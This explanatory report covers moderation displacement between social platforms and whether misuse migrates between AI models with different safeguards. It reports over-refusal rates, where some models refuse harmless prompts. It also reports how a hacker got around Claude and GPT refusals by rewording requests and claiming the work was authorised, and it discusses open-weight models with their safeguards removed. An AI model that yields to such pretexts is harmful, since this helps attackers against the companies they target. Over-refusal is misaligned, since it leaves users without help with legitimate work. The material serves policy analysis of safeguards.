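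In this model, a platform with no moderation can end up almost empty. If a few trolls arrive first and everyone else finds them intolerable, nobody else joins. Banning the trolls can increase both the number of users and the range of opinions on the platform. Suppose every user needs more than half of the posts to suit them, and let θ be the lowest share that any of them requires. The platform can then always choose a rule that keeps at least a fraction 2θ − 1 of the largest group of people who could all be content together. If everyone requires at least 80%, for example, the platform can keep at least 60% of that group.

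This guarantee no longer holds when users are more tolerant, because they may join, attract people whose posts they dislike, and then leave. Better filtering can also shrink a platform. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a forum about a sports league, where filtering attracts fans of a single team, whose posts then drive away people interested in the whole league.

Platforms compete in the model because each user chooses one platform and can read posts from only a limited number of people. If both platforms have enough posts to fill the user's time, the user picks the one with the higher share of posts they like. The table shows an example based on one in the paper, in which every user needs to like at least half of the posts.

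| Group | Share of population | Likes posts from |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | A and B |
| B | 40% | B, C and D |
| C | 45% | B, C and D |
| D | 5% | B, C and D |

A platform with no competitors does best by banning group D, because the ban keeps 95% of the population. Without the ban, group A would like slightly less than half of the posts and leave. But if a rival then opens with no ban, group D joins it. Group C prefers the rival because group A isn't there, and group B follows. The original platform is left with group A, 10% of the population. It would have done better to tolerate group D, losing group A but keeping the other 90%.

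In another example from Dwork and colleagues, most people hold the same opinion and tolerate almost nothing else, while a few people on either side like everything. Nobody in the majority wants to be the first to leave, so the established platform can ban either fringe without losing the majority. They point out that an owner could use this freedom to skew the range of acceptable opinion.

The model therefore gives no general reason to expect platforms' rules to converge. The rival in the table succeeds because its rule is different. The model also assumes that people use one platform at a time, although many use several. Someone who reads news on a strict platform and talks politics on a lax one does not have to choose between them, so both sets of rules can survive.

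### Advertising and subscriptions

Platforms with similar users may also choose different rules because they earn money in different ways. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, modelled users spread evenly along a scale of extremeness. People with more extreme opinions enjoy posting more, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform deletes every post above a limit it chooses, and the people who wrote those posts leave.

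An advertising platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible. A subscription platform can charge a higher fee if its content is more pleasant to read. The table applies the model's equations to an example in which reading is worth at most 0.3 to each user and the pleasure of posting rises from 0 at the mild end to 0.2 at the extreme end.

| Platform | Limit on extremeness | Share of people who join |
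|---|---|---|
| Advertising, without moderation | 1.00 | 54% |
| Advertising, most profitable limit | 0.77 | 77% |
| Subscription, most profitable limit | 0.45 | 45% |

The advertising platform bans the most extreme 23% of people because their posts were keeping the mildest 46% away. The subscription platform is even stricter because it earns more from a smaller group that pays a higher fee. If people care more about posting than reading, neither platform moderates, and the subscription platform has the more extreme content.

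The difference may persist even if the technology improves. Liu and colleagues found that a subscription platform always benefits from more accurate moderation, while an advertising platform may not. They also found that, when platforms do moderate, the advertising platform is laxer than a planner maximising social welfare would be and the subscription platform is stricter, so either could make matters worse by copying the other. Their model has only one platform at a time, so it cannot show how the two would compete.

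### Imitation and pressure from an app store

Platforms sometimes make the same moderation decision without a formal agreement. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) describes how several companies removed Alex Jones soon after Apple did. Mark Zuckerberg decided to ban Jones from Facebook after hearing the news about Apple. Douek suggests that companies like to act together in controversial cases so that no single company takes all the blame.

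A company that many platforms depend on can also force them to moderate more alike. McRae (2025), in *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, studied a change that Google made in July 2022 to the content rules for its Play Store, the main source of apps for Android phones. Gettr was already in the store. Google rejected the app of Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, that August over threatening posts and weak moderation, then accepted it in October. McRae used Gab for comparison because Google had excluded it since 2017, so the new rules gave it no reason to change.

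The study covers 28 million posts by 62,000 users. McRae compared users who had posted many threats with users who had posted few, before and after the change, on Gettr, Truth Social and Gab. On Gettr and Truth Social, users whose earlier posts were one standard deviation more threatening than others' reduced their threats by an additional 40% to 60% of the previous average, relative to Gab. The effect lasted until the study ended in December 2024. McRae found no sign that people who used both Gettr and Gab moved their threats to Gab.

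The effects of Google's change are encouraging evidence that tightening enforcement on several platforms can reduce harm without displacing it. McRae suggests that the change worked because it attracted little publicity and so caused no backlash. But the sample includes only people who were active both before and after the change, so it omits anyone who quit Gettr immediately, and the test for displacement covers only Gab. People also posted less about election fraud, vaccines and the attack on the Capitol, although most of those posts were lawful. An app store can therefore narrow political debate on platforms it does not own.

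### The case for coordinating

Mitts wants platforms to go further and align their rules deliberately, at least for the worst content. The argument that Mitts, in *Why the Fight Against Online Extremism Keeps Failing*, makes for this depends on four premises:

1. Strict moderation on some platforms displaces a large amount of harm to others.
2. The displacement happens because the platforms' rules and enforcement differ.
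3. Platforms can close the gap by coordinating.
4. Coordination prevents more harm than it causes.

The amount of displaced harm varies too much to support a general claim. Total use of fringe sites stayed roughly level after Parler closed, while attention to banned influencers fell sharply. Mitts writes that the current approach leaves extremist movements "only temporarily displaced". This is plausible for organised groups with committed members, but less so for the casual audience of a banned broadcaster.

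There is reasonable evidence that differences in moderation cause some of the movement between platforms. Douek recounts how Islamic State accounts moved from Telegram to Riot, and then to TamTam, as one service after another removed them. But people also choose platforms for their encryption, audience or specialised forums, so identical rules would not stop all movement.

Narrowing the gap between strict and lax platforms can reduce harm only if they move toward effective enforcement. Strict platforms can also narrow it by loosening their own rules. ISD's *As platforms pull back moderation, Islamic State contents grows in reach* (2026) reports that engagement with Islamic State content rose as platforms cut their moderation teams, although the group had not changed how it evaded moderation.

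Evidence is mixed on whether coordination can close the gap. Mitts cites analyses of 60 platforms in which violent groups had fewer safe havens where policies had genuinely converged. Aligned rules also made it harder for groups to keep official accounts, according to Olaizola Rosenblat, but the shift to unofficial accounts offsets some of the benefit. The amount depends on how much of the audience those accounts recover. For example, if an official account averaged 100,000 views per video, 50 supporters averaging 1,000 views each would replace half of its audience.

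Platforms with similar written rules may enforce them differently. Straight Arrow News' *Which social media platforms act as ‘superspreaders’ of hate speech?* reports that TikTok removed 21 of 82 accounts (26%) that a campaign group, the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, had identified as linked to a white nationalist movement. On Instagram, 13 of 201 such accounts (6%) became inaccessible, and on YouTube, 3 of 29 (10%) disappeared. These numbers are small, and some owners may have closed their own accounts, but they show that enforcement can vary widely.

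In the interview with Wang, Mitts accepted that perfect convergence is unrealistic and recommended shared standards and tools instead. One example is ROOST, which offers platforms open-source safety software and is funded by foundations and companies including Google and OpenAI. Shared tools can also protect lawful speech. Douek describes the case of JustPaste.it, a site run by one person in Poland. When Islamic State supporters began to use the site, the owner struggled to moderate Arabic content, and one option was to remove everything in the language. Joining GIFCT gave the site a more precise way to find propaganda.

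Voluntary cooperation can also weaken. Stabile warns that GIFCT's database will become less useful if large platforms with smaller safety teams contribute fewer hashes. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since joint decisions by competitors can raise antitrust questions. A Stanford report that Douek cites recommended that the US Congress exempt some cooperation against disinformation from antitrust law. Lawyers are still debating the matter, and TechFreedom's *The First Amendment's Boundary Between Expression and Commerce* introduces nine contributions on it.

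### Content cartels and censorship creep

The premise that coordination does more good than harm is the hardest to assess, because the costs of coordination fall largely on lawful speech. Douek uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements where platforms jointly remove content or people without adequate oversight. One cost is that a user whose post disappears may not be able to find out which company made the original decision or where to challenge it.

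Joint action can also make a decision look better founded than it is. Facebook, Twitter and Google removed accounts linked to China during the Hong Kong protests and cited information they had shared. It soon emerged that Twitter had also removed innocent accounts. Only Twitter had published its data, so it received most of the criticism, which gave the other companies little incentive to be as open.

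Cartels also let large companies set standards for small ones, which may not have the staff to decide for themselves what counts as "glorification of terrorist acts". If every platform removes the same post, people may assume that each company judged it independently, when one made the decision and the others copied it.

GIFCT has addressed some of the criticism by becoming more open since Douek wrote, but outsiders still cannot see how many posts members remove because of a match.

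The legal scholar Danielle Citron coined the term "censorship creep" for the way a tool built to remove one kind of speech is later used against others. Douek traces this creep from child abuse images to terrorist content. In 2016, social media executives hesitated to build a terrorism database because people disagree about what terrorism is. One tech officer predicted that governments "would all come knocking". By the end of the year, the companies had announced the database. People have since proposed similar cooperation against deepfakes, foreign influence campaigns and hate speech.

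Expansion is not always harmful. GIFCT's broader criteria, for example, began to correct its disproportionate focus on Islamist material. But the risk grows as the definitions become more open to dispute, as with a manipulated video of a politician, which may be a deception or a joke.

### Governments and terrorist lists

Governments can influence many platforms at once through their lists of terrorist organisations. Douek reports that Facebook removed groups designated by the United States, even when a group was part of another country's government. The US government had no equivalent list of domestic white supremacist groups, and Douek gives this as one reason Facebook and Twitter removed Islamic State supporters more often than white supremacists.

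Lists of terrorist groups can change with a government's priorities. In February 2025, the United States designated several drug cartels and other criminal organisations as terrorist groups, and Canada followed under pressure. Stabile reports that senior US officials had threatened to use counterterrorism powers against civil rights activists and alleged supporters of "Antifa", and asks how GIFCT would respond to pressure to cover new targets. GIFCT started from a United Nations list that no single government controls, so a US designation would probably have more effect through the rules of GIFCT's large American members than through GIFCT itself.

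Governments also make mistakes. In April 2019, a French police unit asked the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, to remove more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda. The list included a page of public-domain books from Project Gutenberg and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. If such a list had gone into a shared database, the error could have spread to every platform that used it.

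### Errors that repeat everywhere

Suppose three platforms each use their own moderation system, and each system wrongly removes 5% of lawful posts. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three remove the same lawful post is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If the platforms share one system, the chance is 5%, which is 400 times as high. Each platform makes the same number of mistakes either way, but with a shared system, someone whose post is wrongly removed from one platform cannot publish it on the other two either.

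| Chance that a lawful post is wrongly removed | Three independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| From all three platforms | 0.0125% | 5% |
| From at least one platform | 14.3% | 5% |

The second row shows an advantage of sharing, since fewer posts are wrongly removed from even one platform. Which row matters more depends on the speech. A witness to a war crime may need only one platform to publish a video, while a shopkeeper who advertises on all three loses customers whenever one platform wrongly removes an ad.

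The same arithmetic applies to harmful posts that the systems miss. If each system misses 5% of them, a propaganda video stays up on at least one of the three platforms 14.3% of the time with independent systems and 5% of the time with a shared one. Independent systems therefore make both lawful speech and propaganda more likely to stay up somewhere. This is the central trade-off in convergence, and better software can reduce both kinds of error without removing the trade-off.

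Real systems differ, but they can make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging replies that argue against hate speech. Suppose all three systems in the example wrongly flag the same 1% of lawful posts, and each also makes independent errors on another 4%. About 1% of lawful posts would then be removed from all three platforms, roughly 80 times the share if all errors were independent. Platforms whose systems have similar weaknesses can therefore remove many of the same lawful posts even if they share nothing.

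Researchers call reliance on the same system "algorithmic monoculture". Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a group of decision-makers can make worse choices overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each would otherwise use. Their main example was hiring, so the result doesn't carry over directly to moderation, but it shows that a shared system can't be judged only by its accuracy on one platform.

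A 2008 case shows how far one mistake can spread. The Internet Watch Foundation added an album cover by the rock band Scorpions to its list of child abuse images. As Douek recounts, British internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in the UK temporarily could not edit any Wikipedia page.

### Effects on what people post

Even politically neutral rules can discourage some people from posting. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) models a platform that removes toxic posts regardless of their politics, which gives the remaining posts more readers. If 70% of users support one side, a civil post from the other side that gains 100 readers will reach about 70 opponents and 30 supporters. When the two sides strongly dislike each other, the minority expects more hostility and posts less, while the majority expects more approval and posts more.

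The model covers one platform. If platforms adopted the same rules, the problem would get worse if people in the minority currently escape it by moving to a platform with different rules. But they could still move to a platform where their own side is the majority.

Olaizola Rosenblat also worries that uniform rules could deepen resentment among people who already distrust institutions. Claims of organised censorship become easier to believe if every large platform bans the same person on the same day. This objection is hard to dismiss given Mitts's own argument that extremists recruit through grievance, but uniform rules would also leave resentful users with fewer places to gather.

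### Ways to limit the costs

The most common reply to these objections is to coordinate only on narrow categories. Mitts would limit aligned rules to content that most people consider unacceptable, such as terrorist propaganda and explicit calls for violence. Douek accepts cooperation on child abuse images and possibly on footage like the Christchurch video, but thinks each platform should make and justify its own decisions about lawful, disputed content. Douek counts "glorification of terrorism" as disputed, yet most of the labelled hashes in GIFCT's database have that kind of label. Even supporters of narrow categories may therefore disagree about the main database already in use.

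Independent audits could check whether a shared list stays within its limits, if auditors have enough access. The Global Network Initiative, which Yahoo and Google helped found in 2008, reviewed whether technology companies respected human rights. Edward Snowden's disclosures later showed that its reviews had missed how much data members shared with the US government. Auditors also need to measure the right things. Douek points out that reporting the number of hashes rewards companies for adding more, even inaccurate ones.

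Shared appeals would address correlated error more directly. Douek proposes that when a user successfully challenges a removal on one platform, the correction should go back to the shared database, so that the user does not have to appeal to every company. This could also help users of small platforms that have no proper appeals process. It would work less well when the platforms apply different rules, because one platform's reason for restoring a post may not apply on another.

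Letting each member company decide what to remove is another safeguard, because a wrong hash then does not have to cause a removal everywhere. Douek doubts that small companies have time to check each file, and a company that removes every match automatically exercises little discretion. Software can make discretion easier. Cloudflare, which provides internet services to many websites, lets its clients adjust its tool for detecting child abuse images. But the more freedom members have to make different decisions, the more of the original differences between platforms remain for extremist groups to exploit.

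## Whether users and misuse move between AI models with different safeguards

AI developers, like platforms, differ in their rules and in how they enforce them. Their *safeguards* include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and closing accounts. Someone whose request is refused can take it to another model, which should be easier than changing social networks. Suspended Twitter users who moved to Gab lost almost all their followers, but a scammer doesn't need followers on an AI system to get help writing a message.

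Users and misuse can move between AI models if the models respond differently to the same request, people have access to more than one, and the permissive models are good enough for the task. Recent studies provide evidence for all three conditions, but it is much harder to establish whether refusals and bans cause people to move.

### How much models differ

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Their May 2026 audit collected more than 7.1 million responses to four sets of prompts. Two of the tested models then classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

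The audit measured two errors, refusing a harmless prompt and giving an unsafe answer to a toxic one. The table shows both for five models on OR-Bench, a test whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
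| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of giving unsafe answers to toxic ones. A model that refuses often is therefore not necessarily safe. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can refuse few harmless prompts without being permissive toward misuse.

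Refusal behaviour varied less within model families than across them. On ToxiGen, a hate-speech test, Llama models' refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 6.62% with Llama-2-7B to 8.61% with Llama-3.1-8B, and their rate of unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. Qwen models consistently refused few harmless prompts. A user who dislikes one model's refusals would therefore probably notice a bigger change from switching developers than from switching to a newer model by the same developer.

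The evidence for this family effect is suggestive. Al Hasan and Biswas had few generations to compare, and the differences between the Llama and Qwen families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts and 0.14 for unsafe answers). The two judging models also often differed on which answers were unsafe, so a figure such as DeepSeek's 29.7% depends partly on the judge. The audit did not include closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people can use only through developer-controlled services.

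### How many systems people use

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (March 2026) surveyed users of AI chat systems in late 2025. The 170 active users who gave complete answers used an average of 2.83 systems. More than half (52.9%) used at least three, and 17.6% used just one.

These figures are probably too high for the general public. The researchers recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and nearly 80% of respondents who described their habits used AI chat systems daily. Awan and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which 91% of nearly 2,000 US technology workers used language models. ChatGPT was used by 82%, Gemini by 29% and Claude by 16%. If all these percentages refer to the whole sample, users averaged about 1.4 of the three systems. That average omits other systems, but it suggests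 that people outside groups of enthusiasts use fewer systems each.

Content rules seem to influence some people's choice of chatbot. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated its content policy as their most important reason for adopting it, at 3.69 out of 5. Of 170 written complaints about AI systems, 26 concerned censorship or excessive refusals, second only to the 38 about invented facts. The censorship complaints were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude.

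Awan and colleagues asked whether respondents had changed their main system, but not why. Five of the six people who had switched to Grok came from ChatGPT, but this group is too small to support any conclusion about refusals. The complaints also included blocked creative writing, so a move to a more permissive system may be unrelated to misuse.

### How close the substitutes are

A permissive model is a useful substitute only if it can do the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the leading open-weight models performed on cyberattack tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

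The range of four to seven months comes from two types of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

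The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long attack simulation cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model performed worse than GLM-5.2. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of the open-weight models. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, it can no longer monitor or ban everyone who uses the model, or withdraw the copies.

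AISI's estimate covers only cyber tasks and is a weak guide to future gaps. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI did not predict when open-weight models would match them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results do not measure success against a well-protected company.

The lag of several months between open-weight models and the best models matters most for attacks that only the best models can carry out. It matters much less for tasks that older open-weight models can already do, such as writing a persuasive message, where differences in safeguards may matter more than differences in ability.

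In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), also at AISI, tested 14 language models on requests related to romance scams, the impersonation of company executives and identity theft. Overall, 5.6% of responses included material that a criminal could use immediately, compared with 22.5% of responses from two open-weight models modified to remove their safeguards. The choice of model affected the results more than the type of fraud or the offender's technical skill.

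The modified models had a much smaller advantage in providing information. About 10.7% of their responses contained detailed guidance beyond what the researchers expected from a web search, compared with 7.5% for all models. Even without safeguards, more than three-quarters of responses contained nothing ready to use. A fraudster who switches to a modified model gains some help, but the study contains no evidence that switching would transform what they could do.

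### Whether misuse follows a refusal or ban

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign that continued after ChatGPT refused to help. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what OpenAI says was clearly the same campaign.

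OpenAI concluded that the campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, but did not identify a replacement in its account of the case. The ChatGPT user's other reports claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) went further, reporting that the campaign had probably used Chinese models running on the operators' own computers.

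The user had also given ChatGPT a six-part outline, so people may have finished the plan without any model. If the teams did use Chinese models, they may have started using them before the refusal. The refusal did not stop the campaign, but the case does not show that it caused a switch to another model.

The campaign reached few people. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, had 108. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Moderation by these platforms could thus limit the campaign's audience even though ChatGPT's refusal had not prevented the campaign.

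OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes other operators who used several models. OpenAI disrupted a covert influence operation called "A2Z" in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed another operation linked to the same actor. The actor may have switched to Anthropic's models after OpenAI banned it. But the dates only show when each company discovered the activity, so the actor may have used both companies' models from the beginning.

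A Russian influence operation called "Stop News" tried to return to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned its accounts in 2024. This time it generated far fewer images and mostly wrote text, including descriptions of scenes that it apparently meant to feed into other companies' video generators. The operators were dividing the work between AI systems, much as extremist groups divide theirs between platforms. OpenAI does not report that a refusal led them to the other tools, so they may have chosen them for video quality or price.

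Operators may also prefer a stricter model to a permissive one. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts for a covert campaign, even though OpenAI does not offer the service there and capable Chinese models were available. Extremist groups have also stayed on Telegram when less strict services had fewer users, but a chatbot's appeal depends more on the quality of its answers than on how many people use it.

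Cyberattacks provide more recent evidence that misuse draws on several sources of AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a model, and the resellers sell access without permission.

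Open-weight models and resold access weaken safeguards in different ways. A developer cannot cut off someone who runs its open-weight model privately. Resold access still sends requests through the developer's system, where the model's refusals and filters can apply, but banning a customer may achieve little if that person can buy access through someone else.

The NCSC did not say how many attackers had turned to either source because of a refusal or ban. In an earlier assessment, it had expected most threat groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, so the use of open models does not by itself indicate displacement. The agency also said the attackers' tools gave them no new capability, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

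To measure displacement between models, researchers would need to follow people before and after a refusal and compare them with similar people who got an answer. They could use browsing records, like those Wei and Yang used for Twitter, to detect visits to another chatbot's website, but not to see what someone did with a model on their own computer, where the most determined users might go.

### Sexual deepfakes: two image generators

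The best-documented case of misuse concentrating on models with weak safeguards is the production of sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how they are made and spread. A developer releases a model, other people adapt it to produce sexual content, and a few websites distribute the adapted versions. Some users run these themselves, while others use "nudification" apps, which require no technical skill. The images and videos then spread through social media and messaging services.

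OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but kept the model on its own servers. It filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later found that some sexual content still got through. However, Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual deepfakes of particular people on a large scale.

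Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model in August 2022. Its training data contained sexual images, including some of child abuse. The company attached conditions of use and a filter, but it had no practical way to enforce either on other people's computers. Early deepfakes made with the model mostly depicted celebrities. Within months, other developers released tools that let users target almost anyone who had a few photos online.

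Reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children that involved generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The increase is a rough sign that the problem is growing, but it doesn't measure the number of deepfakes, because the reports also cover offences such as using AI to write instructions for grooming children, and greater awareness may have increased reporting.

The contrast between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion shows how much safeguards can affect the misuse of a model, but it isn't clear evidence that misuse moved from one to the other. DALL-E 2 had no known deepfake community, so there was no drop in activity there to compare with the rise elsewhere. Many people who made deepfakes with Stable Diffusion had probably never tried DALL-E 2. Much of the activity may have been new, because Stable Diffusion made deepfakes cheap and easy for people who lacked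 the skill to make them by hand.

Stability AI's later releases offer a closer comparison. The company filtered sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, but appears to have used such images again for SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted sexual images and adapted models for each version on Civitai, the main site for sharing models that specialise in sexual content. The last two columns are calculated from their counts and ratios.

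| Version | Search results for sexual images | Sexual adapted models | Other adapted models (approximate) | Sexual share of adapted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 76,000 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 128 | 186 | 900 | 17% |
| SDXL | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 28,000 | 41% |

People adapted the filtered version into 99.5% fewer sexual models than its predecessor, but also into about 99% fewer models of other kinds. Most people who adapted models avoided it, so the raw fall overstates the filter's effect. A fairer measure is the sexual share of adapted models, which was about half as large as for version 1. The filter may also have made the version less popular overall, since users complained about the lack of sexual content as well as poor images of celebrities.

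Anyone dissatisfied with the stricter Stable Diffusion 2 could keep using version 1, because Stability AI could not recall the copies that people had downloaded. The counts do not show whether the total number of deepfakes fell while version 2 was the newest release. They also cover sexual images in general, many of which do not depict real people.

### Video models and the sites that share them

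A few open-weight models also dominate sexual AI video production. Kamachee and colleagues identified ten widely downloaded families of video models in October 2025 and counted how often each appeared in searches. Stable Video Diffusion and Alibaba's Wan 2.x together accounted for 86% of the results in three sexual Reddit forums, compared with 40% in three general forums about AI images and video.

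On Civitai and a website that archives its models, Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the sexual results and HunyuanVideo for 16%. Wan 2.x was used to make 94% of the sexual videos counted on Civitai and 91% of the other videos, so its general popularity explains much of its dominance there. Alibaba said it had filtered inappropriate content from the training data but gave almost no details, and the filtering does not seem to have been a strong barrier.

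Closed models with loose safeguards can have the same problem. In late December 2025, people began using Grok's image editor on a large scale to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. At the peak, a researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour. Many of these users had probably never downloaded and run a model, so some of the abuse may have been new rather than a shift from open-weight models.

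Websites that distribute models can also reduce access by removing them. Civitai is particularly important because it offers instructions and ready-made settings as well as models. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, it banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. The news outlet 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the deepfake community.

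Members of that community then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a much broader site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent, so the two sites differed more in how quickly they enforced their rules than in the rules themselves. Some of the models stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Another website exists to preserve Civitai models and other content that moderation might remove.

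This is clear evidence that files moved between sites after a ban. It does not show how much deepfake production moved with them, because nobody has compared how many people used the models before and after. People who had relied on Civitai might not know about the copies or might struggle to use them without its instructions. But a single download is enough to produce any number of images, so even a rarely visited archive can do considerable harm.

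The ban did not remove every suspicious model from Civitai either. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often appear in the names of models for making sexual deepfakes or child abuse images, and found more than 29,000 matching models, particularly on Civitai. A name does not prove a model's purpose, so the total shows how many models the sites would have to check, not how many are abusive.

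Governments have intervened at different points in the supply chain. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act targets the distribution of nonconsensual intimate images, while an Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state sue developers whose image generators lack reasonable safeguards against deepfakes. The EU has banned nudification apps since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

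The EU ban is too recent for there to be evidence of its effects. It could deter casual users, who depend on apps that are easy to find and use. People with an open-weight model on their computers can keep making deepfakes without an app, so a fall in visits to nudification services would not by itself show how much production had fallen.

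## What a mixed market means for releasing an AI system

A developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests can expect some refused users to try another company's model. The *replaceability argument* is that these refusals prevent no harm, because switching is easy and the other model helps just as well.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes a strong version of this argument about hacking. Uren writes that ordinary attacks no longer need the best models, and that a criminal can run a good enough one locally. Uren therefore argues that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems, because keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". Aspen Digital, an American policy organisation, similarly warned in mid-2026 that restricting access to the most capable models may become less effective as open-weight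 models catch up.

### How much a refusal prevents

If the premises are only partly true, a refusal still prevents some harm. A simple formula gives the amount:

share of harm prevented = 1 − *s* × *c*

Here *s* is the share of refused users who switch to another system and get help there, and *c* is how useful that system is compared with the one that refused. "Harm" means the additional harm the model's help would have made possible, since a scammer can do some damage without AI.

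Suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 scammers, and 300 of them find another model that is half as useful. Those 300 do about as much additional harm as 150 scammers would have done with the original chatbot, so the refusal prevents about 85% of the additional harm that all 1,000 would have done with it.

| Share who switch and succeed (*s*) | Relative usefulness of the substitute (*c*) | Harm prevented |
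|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% |

The product *s* × *c* is a displacement ratio measured in harm. The replaceability argument is fully correct only if the ratio is 1, which requires every refused user to find an equally good substitute. Nobody has measured *s* for an AI model, so the values in the table are illustrative.

The formula treats all refused users as equally harmful. If the 300 who switch are the most determined scammers and would have caused 80% of the harm, *s* should be 0.8, and the refusal prevents only 60% of it. The most active members of banned Reddit communities were the most likely to move. The same may happen with AI, but this is an inference from a different kind of service.

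The formula also assumes that the model refuses every harmful request. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who attacked at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten policy violations between them. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, stressed that the work was authorised, and got an answer. The easiest way around a refusal may therefore be to reword the request. Stricter refusals would not fully solve this, because an authorised security tester asks for much the same help as a criminal.

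### Whether the substitute is as good

Most refused users can reach another system, since many already use several and anyone can download an open-weight model. It is less certain that the other system will help them just as well, and that depends on the task. Uren thinks the Addis Ababa hacker could now automate the same attacks with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, but accepts that such models cannot yet run a whole campaign unaided. Aspen Digital reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models.

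The software around a model, called a *harness*, can narrow the gap by connecting the model to tools, files and a memory of earlier work. The security researcher Niels Provos used a harness with older models that anyone could buy access to, and reproduced some of the findings of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. An attacker can also keep a good harness when changing models, which raises *c* and makes switching easier.

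Switching still takes time and effort. Uren points to Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against the services that criminals use to infect computers. Police took down one such service, Bumblebee, in May 2024, but its operators had it running again within five months. Customers of disrupted services moved to Rhadamanthys, a program for stealing passwords and other data, until police disrupted that too in November 2025. They could find newer alternatives, but the security company Proofpoint noted that they had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attack methods. The takedowns also made criminals more suspicious of each other. Changing chatbots is probably much easier than replacing malware, so this evidence supports only the general point that moving to a good substitute usually takes some effort.

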